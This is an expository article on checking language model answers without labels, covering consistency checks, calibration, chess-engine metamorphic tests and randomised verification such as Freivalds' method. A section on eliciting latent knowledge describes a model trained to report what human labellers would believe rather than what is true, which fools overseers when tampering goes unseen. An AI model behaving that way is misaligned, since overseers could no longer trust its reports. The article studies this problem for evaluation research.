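# Checking language model answers without ground truth: what tests of consistency, coherence and expected complexity can and cannot show

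## When labels are missing or do not settle the task

People increasingly ask language models questions whose answers nobody can look up, so they need a way to judge a reply without having the right one to compare it with. One family of methods checks for features that correct answers must have. For example, the correct answer to a question stays the same when someone rewords it without changing its meaning, and correct probabilities for rain and for no rain tomorrow add up to one. Similarly, if a task requires a complicated rule, a model that answers "yes" to everything is not doing the task. When a model's answers lack a feature that correct answers must have, at least one of them is wrong. It is harder to say what follows when the answers do have these features, and hardest to say whether any collection of them can show that the model is doing the task its evaluators meant.

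Where right answers are available, evaluators normally use a labelled test set. They collect questions, get an answer to each from people or from records (the label), and count how often the model's answer matches. The score measures agreement with the labels, but evaluators use it to estimate how often the model will give the ground truth, which is the correct answer to a question whether or not anyone can obtain it. This requires them to assume that every question has a single correct answer, that the labels give it, and that later questions will resemble those in the test. They also assume, usually without noticing, that only one rule fits the labels. The intended task is the rule from questions to answers that they want the model to follow, and a high score is evidence that the model follows it only to the extent that other rules would have scored lower.

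A task may not have a single correct answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of how people label data, contrasts digit recognition, where it is reasonable to treat all labellers as approximating the same truth, with toxicity detection, where their disagreement may reflect several coherent readings. It takes work to tell these two kinds of task apart, because people also disagree about items that are simply hard. Labels can be a problem even for questions with exactly one right answer.

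### Labels that cost too much and labels nobody can have

Sometimes ground truth is available but expensive. A hospital could ask three specialists to review every answer a model gives about a scan, but it would then pay for the labour it had hoped to save. A check that needs no labels saves money here, and evaluators can test the check by buying labels for a few hundred answers and counting how many of the errors it caught.

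Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, distinguish this from cases where no one can know the truth at the time, and the ground truth is "unknown (but it exists)". For example, anyone who wants to grade a forecast of who will win an election in 2028 has to wait for the result. Waiting does not help with a chess position. The rules already determine whether White wins, draws or loses with best play on both sides, but the computation needed to find the result is missing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an input can completely determine an output that is still intractable to work out.

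Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, rates chess positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and no human can tell whether a rating of 0.3 was right. People can let the engine play whole games, which shows that its ratings are good overall but does not check any single rating. Fluri and colleagues add the example of a court that jails a suspect because a model predicted another crime. The court will not find out whether the suspect would have committed that crime if left free.

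Programmers have known both situations for decades. A software test runs a program on an input and needs some way to decide whether the output is correct, which testers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. An oracle is easy to find for a function that identifies leap years, the running example in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026). The function should reject 1900, for instance, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For most programs nobody has the correct outputs to hand, and the difficulty of judging outputs without them is called the oracle problem. A person can inspect each output, but Barr and colleagues treat the effort this takes as a research problem of its own. Testers also use partial substitutes, such as checking that every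 year the function accepts is divisible by 4 (which would miss a function that wrongly accepts 1900), or running two programs that should agree and investigating every disagreement. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one, and they argue that the question to ask about any verdict is what one would cite to defend it. Just over half of those studies had no specification of the program's behaviour to cite.

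### Labels that fit two tasks

Even when evaluators have labels and every label is correct, the labels may not settle what the model is doing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions it might take, and predicting this well requires it to work out a good deal about what will happen in the room. Its developers also want it to answer questions about the room, and they train it on cases that people have labelled after watching the video and reading the list of actions. A good enough trick would fool even careful labellers, so the developers use only simple cases in which any tampering is obvious.

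The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later post on the same problem, contrasts an untouched diamond with a hacked camera. With some further cases added, and with the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in every row, the example looks like this:

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Label | Rule: report what is true | Rule: report what the labellers would believe |
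|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and holds a photograph of it up to the lens, fingers showing | A photograph and fingers | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy, out of sight | What looks like the diamond | None | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera an old recording | The diamond | None | No | Yes |

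Both rules match all three labels. They give different answers once a trick succeeds, which is when the owner of the diamond most needs a correct one.

Christiano and colleagues call a model that follows the truth-reporting rule a direct translator, and one that reports what the labellers would believe a human simulator. In their example, both the system and the labeller reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The system's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the labeller's has one for the diamond's location. A direct translator searches the points for the diamond and reports its location in the labeller's terms, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from only the predicted video and the list of actions, even if the system's own net places the diamond in the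 robber's pack.

A direct translator can still be wrong, because if the trick fools the system too, the translator passes the mistake on. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore separate truthfulness, which is giving a variable's actual value, from honesty, which is giving the value that is most probable given the model's beliefs. They prove that in suitable environments the two coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information, so describing the direct translator loosely as reporting what is true does little harm.

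The same problem arises outside the vault example. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from programs an engineer has marked correct or incorrect. Even if every mark is right, "is this program correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers throughout the training set. The answers differ for a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a chatbot that could learn either to tell the truth or to tell people what they already believe. If it learns the second rule and someone asks it for a superintelligent insight, it replies that the person's outgroup causes all problems.

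Mistaken labels are a worse problem, because they can make a test set rank the wrong model first. If the labellers were wrong about ten of 1,000 cases and the system was right about all 1,000, a direct translator agrees with 990 of the labels and a human simulator agrees with all of them, so the human simulator scores higher. Christiano and colleagues noted that training would favour the human simulator for the same reason. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, then every model that gets the best possible feedback from the evaluator in all circumstances is a simulator of the evaluator.

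Their result for flawless labels is weaker. If the evaluator makes no errors on the training cases but would err on some others, a training method that does not favor any of the models that do equally well in training may produce the simulator. The theorem does not show how likely this is, and a real training method may well favor some of those models over others. The system already has a picture of the room, so reading answers off that picture seems the natural thing to learn. But a human produced the labels, so simulating a human is in some sense the correct way to reproduce them. Christiano and colleagues did not think it obvious which rule training would find, and the center's prize contest drew 197 proposals for influencing which one it finds. The dispute makes no difference to evaluation, because a test score depends only on the answers to the labelled questions, not on how the model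 produced them.

### Trust, and the quantities people measure

A model is trustworthy on some kind of question if people have good grounds to rely on its answers as answers to the intended task, including the answers nobody has labelled. Trust in this sense depends on the grounds as well as on the answers, so it excludes both a human simulator with a perfect score and a direct translator about which nobody has any evidence. Mughal and Bilal similarly tie trust in a test oracle to the independent grounds available for its verdicts rather than to a measured error rate.

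Several measurable quantities are relevant to trustworthiness, and writers often confuse them. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right. Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to a particular answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that wrongly counts two r's in "strawberry" with high confidence.

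Uncertainty describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from confidence, as does *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026), which treats uncertainty as a property of the problem and confidence as a property of a single prediction. For example, two models might each be 50% confident that a treaty was signed in Paris. Model A puts the remaining 50% on Lyon, while model B divides it equally among ten other towns. The models are equally confident, but B is more uncertain. Its Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread, is about 2.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for A.

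A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that of the answers it gives with 80% confidence about 80% are right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rely mainly on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. This guesser is perfectly calibrated, but so is a model that is always certain and always right, which scores 0. The Brier score evidently rewards knowledge as well as calibration. To isolate the direction of the error, ffrench-Constant and colleagues average pᵢ − yᵢ without squaring it. The result is positive for an overconfident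 model and negative for an underconfident one.

They conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The evidence for the claim as stated is thin, because Claude Opus 4.6, their best-calibrated model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both have a Brier score of 0.103. Their human volunteer is a better example, with a score of 0.105 and an accuracy of only 70.5%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. This is a problem for using stated confidence in place of labels, because the questions without labels tend to be the hard ones.

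Calibration cannot make up for missing labels. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, points out that measuring calibration requires an outside source of ground truth, because a model cannot compute for itself whether its answers were correct. Measuring accuracy requires one too. If the only available labels fit two tasks, neither measure can show which task the model is doing, and a human simulator can be accurate and well calibrated by those labels.

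Consistency is agreement among a model's answers to repeated, reworded or logically related questions. Evaluators can measure it using only the answers, but it gives them little evidence that those answers are correct. A model that finds two r's in "strawberry" every time is perfectly consistent and wrong. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) measures a similar problem in coding models, using task descriptions that left open what the program should do. On 50.3% to 73.0% of such tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved alike. With 25 programs per task, the figure was still 23.8% to 61.6%. On those tasks, an evaluator who looked for disagreement would not learn that the description had more than one reading, or whether the model had picked the one its user meant.

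## What a property check is and what a failed check proves

When a model's answers do conflict, an evaluator can prove that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. Fluri and colleagues state the argument in general form. Take a model f and questions x₁, …, xₙ whose correct answers are y₁, …, yₙ. The evaluator needs two relations that a person can verify. P is a relation among the questions, and Q is a relation that must hold among the correct answers whenever P holds among the questions. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

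P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Suppose that P holds for some questions and the model's answers violate Q. Because P holds, the correct answers y₁, …, yₙ satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. We can conclude this without knowing the values of y₁, …, yₙ.

For example, someone asks a model how many prime numbers are below 10 million and how many below 20 million. P is the fact that the second limit is higher, and Q is the requirement that the second count be at least as large as the first. If the model answers 700,000 and 650,000, the violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. Both are wrong, since the true counts are 664,579 and 1,270,607, but the violation alone doesn't prove that.

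A property check tests whether outputs have a feature that correct outputs must have. The check is sound if correct answers never fail it. This requires P to hold for the questions asked, and Q to always follow from P.

### One answer, several answers, several models

Some checks need only one output. A route from Lisbon to Oslo has to start in Lisbon, and a list the model was asked to sort has to be in order. In these checks, Q usually has to refer to the question as well as the answer. The notation above does not allow for that, but the proof is the same.

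Other checks compare several outputs of one model. The evaluator may ask the same question repeatedly, or change it in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. Software testers call a rule that links such a change to its effect a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the technique by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines these relations as "necessary properties of the target function or algorithm" that link several inputs to their expected outputs. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing.

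Evaluators can also compare different models. If two models give incompatible answers to one question, at least one model is wrong. A variant that takes less computation has a second model score an answer that the first has already written. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that this requires a single pass through the second model, whereas methods that compare repeated samples typically generate three to five full answers. But a low score alone does not prove that the answer is wrong, because the second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer.

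Comparing two models' answers to one question does not reveal a mistake that both make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, detect some such mistakes by giving both models a claim and its complement, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so if both models accept both claims, both have accepted a false one. In their worked example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they both accept the true claim too. An evaluator without labels can count the six and conclude that the models share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the evaluator cannot distinguish these answers from correct ones.

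Gorbett and colleagues tested this method using 15 open-weight models. It certified 30% to 78% of shared errors after a correction for the models' bias towards answering yes. Without the correction, the range was 71% to 98%, because the bias led the models to accept both claims too readily.

### How much error a failure rate proves

A failure rate also puts a floor under the error rate. Suppose an evaluator checks N groups of n questions, with no question in more than one group, and a share v of the groups fails a sound check. Each failed group contains at least one wrong answer, so at least vN of the nN answers are wrong:

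error rate ≥ v/n

If 120 of 1,000 pairs of answers fail the check, at least 120 of the 2,000 answers (6%) are wrong. The true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, because wrong answers can also pass the check.

The condition about overlapping groups is easy to break. If an evaluator compares one question with ten rewordings, and the model gets only the original wrong, all ten pairs fail and v/n is 50%, but only one of the 11 answers is wrong. The formula still holds if the evaluator counts an answer once for every pair it appears in, but few readers would understand "error rate" that way.

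For numerical answers, the size of a conflict matters as well. Suppose two answers should both equal some unknown y, and they differ by d. By the triangle inequality,

d = |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ |f(x₁) − y| + |y − f(x₂)|

If two numerical answers to the same question differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so the larger error is at least d/2. For example, if a model puts a town's population at 40,000 under one wording and 52,000 under another, at least one estimate is off by 6,000 or more. Both are off by exactly 6,000 if the true population is 46,000, and otherwise one is off by more.

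### Programs that disagree

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, apply the same reasoning to programs. A model writes two programs independently from one task description, and the evaluator runs both on the same randomly chosen input. Let I be the probability that the outputs differ, and E the probability that a single program's output is wrong. The outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the probability of that is at most E + E. Therefore

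I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2

This is the v/n bound for pairs. Valentin and colleagues call I the model's incoherence on the task. "Disagreement rate" is plainer and avoids confusion with the coherence of probabilities.

The evaluators tested 16 models on two collections of short Python exercises, 426 tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the evaluators ran on 1,000 inputs made by altering the collection's own test inputs. Both collections include a correct program for every task, so the true error rate was available for comparison.

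| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Mean disagreement rate | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Error rate that the disagreement proves | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Tasks with some error on which programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| False alarms | None | None |

The bound is correct but weak, certifying about a fifth of the actual error on MBPP and about a quarter on HumanEval. Disagreement is better for detecting errors, since it occurred on about two-thirds of the tasks where at least one program was wrong. The abstract misreports this share of tasks as a share of incorrect programs. Ranking the models by disagreement also gave nearly the same order as ranking them using the reference programs, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

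The absence of false alarms follows from the theorem, since programs that are right on every input all give the same outputs. But the theorem assumes that each task has one correct behaviour, and the study took that behaviour from the reference program. When a description allows two readings, programs that follow different readings will give different outputs, and the study counts one of them as wrong even if a user would have accepted either. Valentin and colleagues list ambiguous descriptions among the threats to their results.

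The average detection rate also combines very different rates for individual models. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), the extended version of the study, reports figures for all 16. On HumanEval, disagreement exposed 92% of the faulty tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, the least accurate model, but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the two most accurate. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap, because the figure for DeepSeek-Coder R1 was 75%, though its error rate was only about one percentage point higher than theirs. The Claude models' programs hardly ever differed from one another, so there was little disagreement to expose their errors.

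Evaluators can produce more disagreement by sampling more programs or sampling more randomly. With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. The cost rose in proportion to the number of programs. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 raised the detection rate from 54% to 81%.

### Chess positions that should get the same rating

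In chess, evaluators have exact rules and a model that plays better than they do. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 to 1, and let it examine 400 nodes (steps in its search through possible continuations) before each rating. They switched off the settings that make its output vary from run to run, so chance explains almost none of the differences they found.

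They used four rules. A forced move, where the player has only one legal option, should leave the rating unchanged, since the player had no choice to get wrong. Rotating or reflecting the board should not matter if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, because pawns and castling are all that give the board a direction. Exchanging White's and Black's positions, including whose turn it is, should give the player to move the same rating as before. Finally, the rating should stay about the same after the engine plays the move it recommends, since it is supposed to assume best play already. (Leela rates a position for whoever is to move, so after a move the evaluators reversed the sign.)

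For three of the rules they took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for rotations and reflections they generated 200,000 positions at random, giving both sides the same four pieces besides pawns. The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount:

| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
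|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Ratings before and after a forced move differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of pairs. At least one rating in each of those pairs was off by more than 0.025, so at least about 3% of all the ratings in this test were. Large failures were rare, but about 180 of the pawnless positions had ratings more than 0.5 apart, so at least one rating for each was off by more than 0.25, an eighth of the whole scale. The rows are not quite comparable, because for rotations and reflections the evaluators applied seven transformations to each position and recorded the largest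 difference, which gave each position more chances to fail.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Under the recommended-move rule, ratings differed by more than 0.1 in 32.9% of cases when the engine examined one node, in 2.6% at 400 nodes and in 0.5% at 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. Stockfish, an engine with a different search method, also violated all four rules.

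Fluri and colleagues then searched for failures instead of sampling at random. Their genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random pawnless positions, keeps those whose rating changes most when the board is rotated by 180 degrees, and produces new positions by swapping pieces between them and making small random changes. It restarts after 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 nodes and 50,000 positions for each method, the algorithm found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. The ninefold gain they report therefore rests on about 45 positions against five. Differences above 0.05 were less common among the algorithm's positions (8.9% against 15.0%), as one would expect from a method that selects for the largest differences.

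A search like this is a good way to show that severe errors exist. It does not estimate how common they are, because v is now measured on positions that the algorithm selected for failing. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, an evaluator still has to sample from ordinary use.

### What a failure leaves open

A failed check does not identify which answer is wrong. Suppose Leela rates a pawnless position at 0.1 in seven of its eight orientations and at 0.8 in the eighth. The best guess may well be that the 0.8 is wrong, but the ratings fit equally well with a true value of 0.8 and seven errors that share a cause. Gorbett and colleagues prove the corresponding point for pairs of claims. If two models both accept a claim and reject its complement, they could both be right or both be wrong, and the evaluator would observe the same verdicts either way.

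Locating the error requires further information. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance. The move allowed White to force checkmate, which a person can verify on the board, so the earlier rating and the recommendation were wrong. When this rule is broken, the error could be in either rating or in the recommendation, because a poor move can make the ratings differ even if both are accurate.

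How much the error matters is a separate question. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Méndez and colleagues had found many violations of similar rules in Stockfish. The original experiment let the engine look only ten half-moves ahead and included random positions and checkmate puzzles. The violations reappeared under the same conditions. For instance, when White and Black changed places, about 10% of positions failed even at the loosest tolerance, which allowed differences of up to one pawn's value.

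Martin and colleagues then took 21,000 positions from real games and had Stockfish search 20 half-moves ahead. Violations of the rotation rule fell to 3.4% on average across the tolerances they tried, and almost to zero once they allowed differences of more than 0.3 pawns. Greater depth did not help on the original collection, where violations of the exchange rule became more common. But in a sample of 200 realistic positions, every violation disappeared beyond some depth. They concluded that the differences were "not a bug, but a feature" of how engines search, and traced most of them to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Transforming the board changes that order, and therefore which lines the engine explores before it stops. When they forced the orders to match, most of the differences vanished.

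That verdict does not affect the proof. Two equivalent positions have the same true value, so an engine that rates them differently has misjudged at least one. The replication does weaken the inference from an inaccurate rating to a fault worth fixing, since a player who waits a few seconds may get the same rating for both positions. But Leela's losing rook move came from a real game, where the error would have decided the result. A failure rate does not distinguish these cases, so an evaluator who cares about the difference has to check whether the error changes a decision.

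A model may also fail a check because the check is flawed. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six language models on chess positions, including 500 pawnless positions and their 180-degree rotations. In 223 of these pairs, one side could still castle in the original but not in the rotated version, so the two were not strictly equivalent. To limit the effect, they kept a pair only if Stockfish's ratings of the two positions were within 0.8 pawns of each other. No model gave both positions ratings within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs, often because it declared the rotated position illegal. The difference in castling rights is unlikely to explain failures this large and frequent.

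When failures are rarer, faulty pairs can account for all of them. If a share u of the groups breaks the rule's conditions, those groups could produce up to uN of the failures, and the bound becomes

error rate ≥ (v − u)/n

If 12% of pairs fail and 3% are malformed, at least 4.5% of the answers are wrong. If the share of malformed pairs is as large as the share that fail, the failures don't prove that any answer is wrong. In most of the Leela tests, software made exact transformations, so almost no pairs were malformed and even a failure rate of 0.01% was informative. A language model that writes paraphrases will sometimes change the meaning, which would make such a low failure rate uninformative.

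### Hard and soft rules

Fluri and colleagues mostly use hard rules, which hold without exception. They describe this as preferring soundness (every violation is a real error) to completeness (the checks find every error). Using a tolerance involves the same tradeoff, since ignoring rating differences below 0.25 avoids flagging small discrepancies that might be harmless but also misses some real mistakes.

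A soft rule is one that correct answers usually satisfy. For example, two summaries of the same report should normally mention the same main findings, but two good summaries can differ. Soft rules apply to many more tasks than hard rules and can expose errors that no hard rule can detect, but they also produce false alarms that somebody has to sort out.

A pair of answers flagged by a soft rule is less likely to contain an error when the model makes fewer errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs contain an error. A hard rule might flag 20 of them and no correct pairs. A soft rule might flag 60 of them along with 5% of the 900 correct pairs, which is 45, so 57% of the pairs it flags contain an error. If a better model makes errors in only ten of the 1,000 pairs, then at the same rates the hard rule flags two pairs, both with errors. The soft rule flags six pairs with errors and about 50 correct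 ones, so only 11% of the pairs it flags contain an error.

As models improve and errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the failures that a soft rule flags. This complicates a forecast by Fluri and colleagues, who expect that evaluators may then have to relax soundness to find enough errors, and that humans or trustworthy models will vet the results. Vetting is also hardest where nobody knows the ground truth, because a person who cannot answer the original question may be unable to say whether two conflicting answers to it are both acceptable.

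## When passing a check does prove correctness

For some tasks, passing a check shows that an answer is right, even if nobody could have found it unaided. Few people can find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that a model has found them. This works because checking is much easier than finding, and because every pair that passes is correct. Most consistency checks don't guarantee correctness, because wrong answers can agree with each other.

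### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster way to check a product than recomputing it. Suppose a program returns D as the product AB. The checker picks a random column x of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with Dx. If D is right, the two agree for every x, so the check is sound. If D is wrong, they can still agree by chance.

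Vaswani (2024), in *CMPT 210*, a university course on probability, uses this example, where semicolons separate the rows:

A = [0 1; 1 0] and B = [1 0; 1 1], with the claimed product D = [1 1; 0 1]

The true product is [1 1; 1 0], so the second row of D is wrong. There are only four columns the checker could pick:

| x | Bx | A(Bx) | Dx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
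| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Fail |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | Pass |

Half of the columns expose the error, and no wrong product can do better than that. To see why, let E = AB − D. If D is wrong, E has a nonzero entry, say Eᵢⱼ in row i and column j. Entry i of Ex is then

Eᵢⱼxⱼ + ω

where ω collects the contributions of the other digits of x. Whatever ω is, at most one of the two possible values of xⱼ makes this sum zero. Since xⱼ is an independent coin flip, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

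A wrong product passes m independent trials with probability at most (1/2)ᵐ, which is about one in a million for 20 trials. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product takes a billion. Lecture slides from Georgetown University describe a variant that needs fewer trials. It sets x = (r, r², …, rⁿ) for a random r from a finite number system, so each entry of A(Bx) and Dx becomes a polynomial in r of degree at most n. Two different polynomials of that degree agree on at most n values of r, so one trial misses an error with probability at most n divided by the number of possible values of r.

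These bounds don't depend on how the program goes wrong. The Georgetown slides present the check as a way to verify an untrusted party's claim. It works even if that party chose D to deceive the checker, as long as they committed to D before the checker picked x.

### Programs that check other programs

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, gave this kind of test a general definition. A checker takes an input I and a program P that is supposed to solve some problem. It can run P on any inputs it likes before it outputs a verdict. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* states the two requirements:

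- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" for every I.
- If P's answer to I is wrong, the checker outputs "buggy" with very high probability.

If P is right on I but wrong on another input, the checker may return either verdict. A verdict of "correct" therefore applies only to P's answer on I, while "buggy" means that P is wrong on some input, possibly not I. The checker also has to be simpler than any known program for the problem. Otherwise it could just solve the problem again, and it might have bugs too.

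Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism tests an answer from an untrusted program P by running P on further graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Wikipedia's *Graph isomorphism problem* outlines the procedure for when P answers that two graphs are isomorphic. The checker marks one point in each graph by a small change and runs P on the marked graphs. If P now answers no, the checker moves the second mark and tries again. Continuing this way, it either builds a complete matching of the points, which it can verify by comparing the lines of the two graphs, or finds that P's answers conflict.

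If P answers no, there is no matching to inspect, so the checker flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, a correct P answers yes exactly when the coin chose the first. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so P's answer matches the coin with probability 1/2. A false "no" therefore passes m rounds with probability (1/2)ᵐ. This consistency check only compares P's answers with one another, but it proves the original answer because a false one can pass only by luck.

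*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, in principle, every computation has a short certificate of correctness, given either a new complexity assumption or a random oracle, which is an idealised source of random values. But someone has to specify the computation, and few questions that people ask a language model come with a program that would output the right answer.

### A strict test that many functions pass

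A test can be mathematically exact and very hard to pass by luck without identifying the right answer. The standard example is a test for linear functions devised by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. Take strings of n binary digits and add them digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. A function f that turns each string into a single digit is linear if

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all x and y. One linear function is parity, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The test picks x and y at random and fails f if the equation does not hold.

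Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, write Err(f) for the probability that one trial fails, and Dist(f) for the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. For binary strings, Err(f) is at least Dist(f). The proof uses a score c for each linear function, equal to the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. By a standard result in Fourier analysis, the squares of these scores add up to 1, and the probability of passing minus the probability of failing is the sum of their cubes. Therefore

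1 − 2Err(f) = Σc³ ≤ max c = 1 − 2Dist(f)

If f differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs, it fails each trial with probability at least 10%, so its chance of passing 44 trials is below 1%.

A program that keeps passing is thus almost certainly close to some linear function, but may not be close to the intended one. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) shows that each linear function has the form f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, where the string a determines which digits count. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so there are 2ⁿ linear functions. If the intended task is to compute the parity of four-digit strings, a program that returns the first digit passes every trial, and so does one that always returns 0, but each is wrong on half the strings. Similarly, many different sets of answers to the same questions can be coherent.

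If an evaluator knows in advance that the intended function is linear, n labels are enough to work out the correct output for all 2ⁿ strings. The correct output for 1000 is a₁, for 0100 it is a₂, and so on, so the evaluator needs labels only for the n strings containing a single 1.

### Repairing a program that is mostly right

Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that a program which passes can then be corrected. To correct the output for x, the evaluator picks a random y and computes f(y) + f(x + y). For example, suppose a parity program gets x = 1011 wrong. If y = 0110, then x + y = 1101. The program returns 0 for 0110 and 1 for 1101, which add up to 1, the right answer for 1011.

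Although x is fixed, y and x + y are each uniformly random. If the program is wrong on a share ε of all strings, its outputs on y and x + y are both right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Lecture notes from MIT use an error rate of 1/8, which makes each corrected output right with probability at least 3/4. A majority vote over 25 choices of y is then right more than 99% of the time. Once ε reaches 1/4, the guarantee for a single choice falls to 1/2, and the vote may not help.

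The vote also recovers whichever linear function the program mostly computes. If the program usually returns the first digit, the vote changes its other answers to the first digit, including any that happened to give the right parity.

The method has no obvious equivalent for language models, because it has to turn a particular question into random questions of the same kind. Rewording a question does not do this. A model that misunderstands the question may misunderstand every rewording, and a majority vote would then favor the wrong answer.

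### Specifications that do not say what their author meant

A check proves correctness when every output that passes it, given the input, is correct. For given matrices A and B, only D = AB satisfies A(Bx) = Dx for every x, so a D that passes must be the right product. By contrast, every linear function satisfies the linearity equation, so passing it does not prove that a function is parity. If a task has several right answers, the check only has to exclude the wrong ones. For example, checking for clashes proves a timetable correct if the request was for one without clashes, but not if the request was for the shortest possible one.

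Formal proofs meet this condition too. When a statement and its proof are written in a formal language, a computer can verify every step. If the proof passes and the checking software works, the statement follows from the axioms, regardless of how long the proof is or what produced it.

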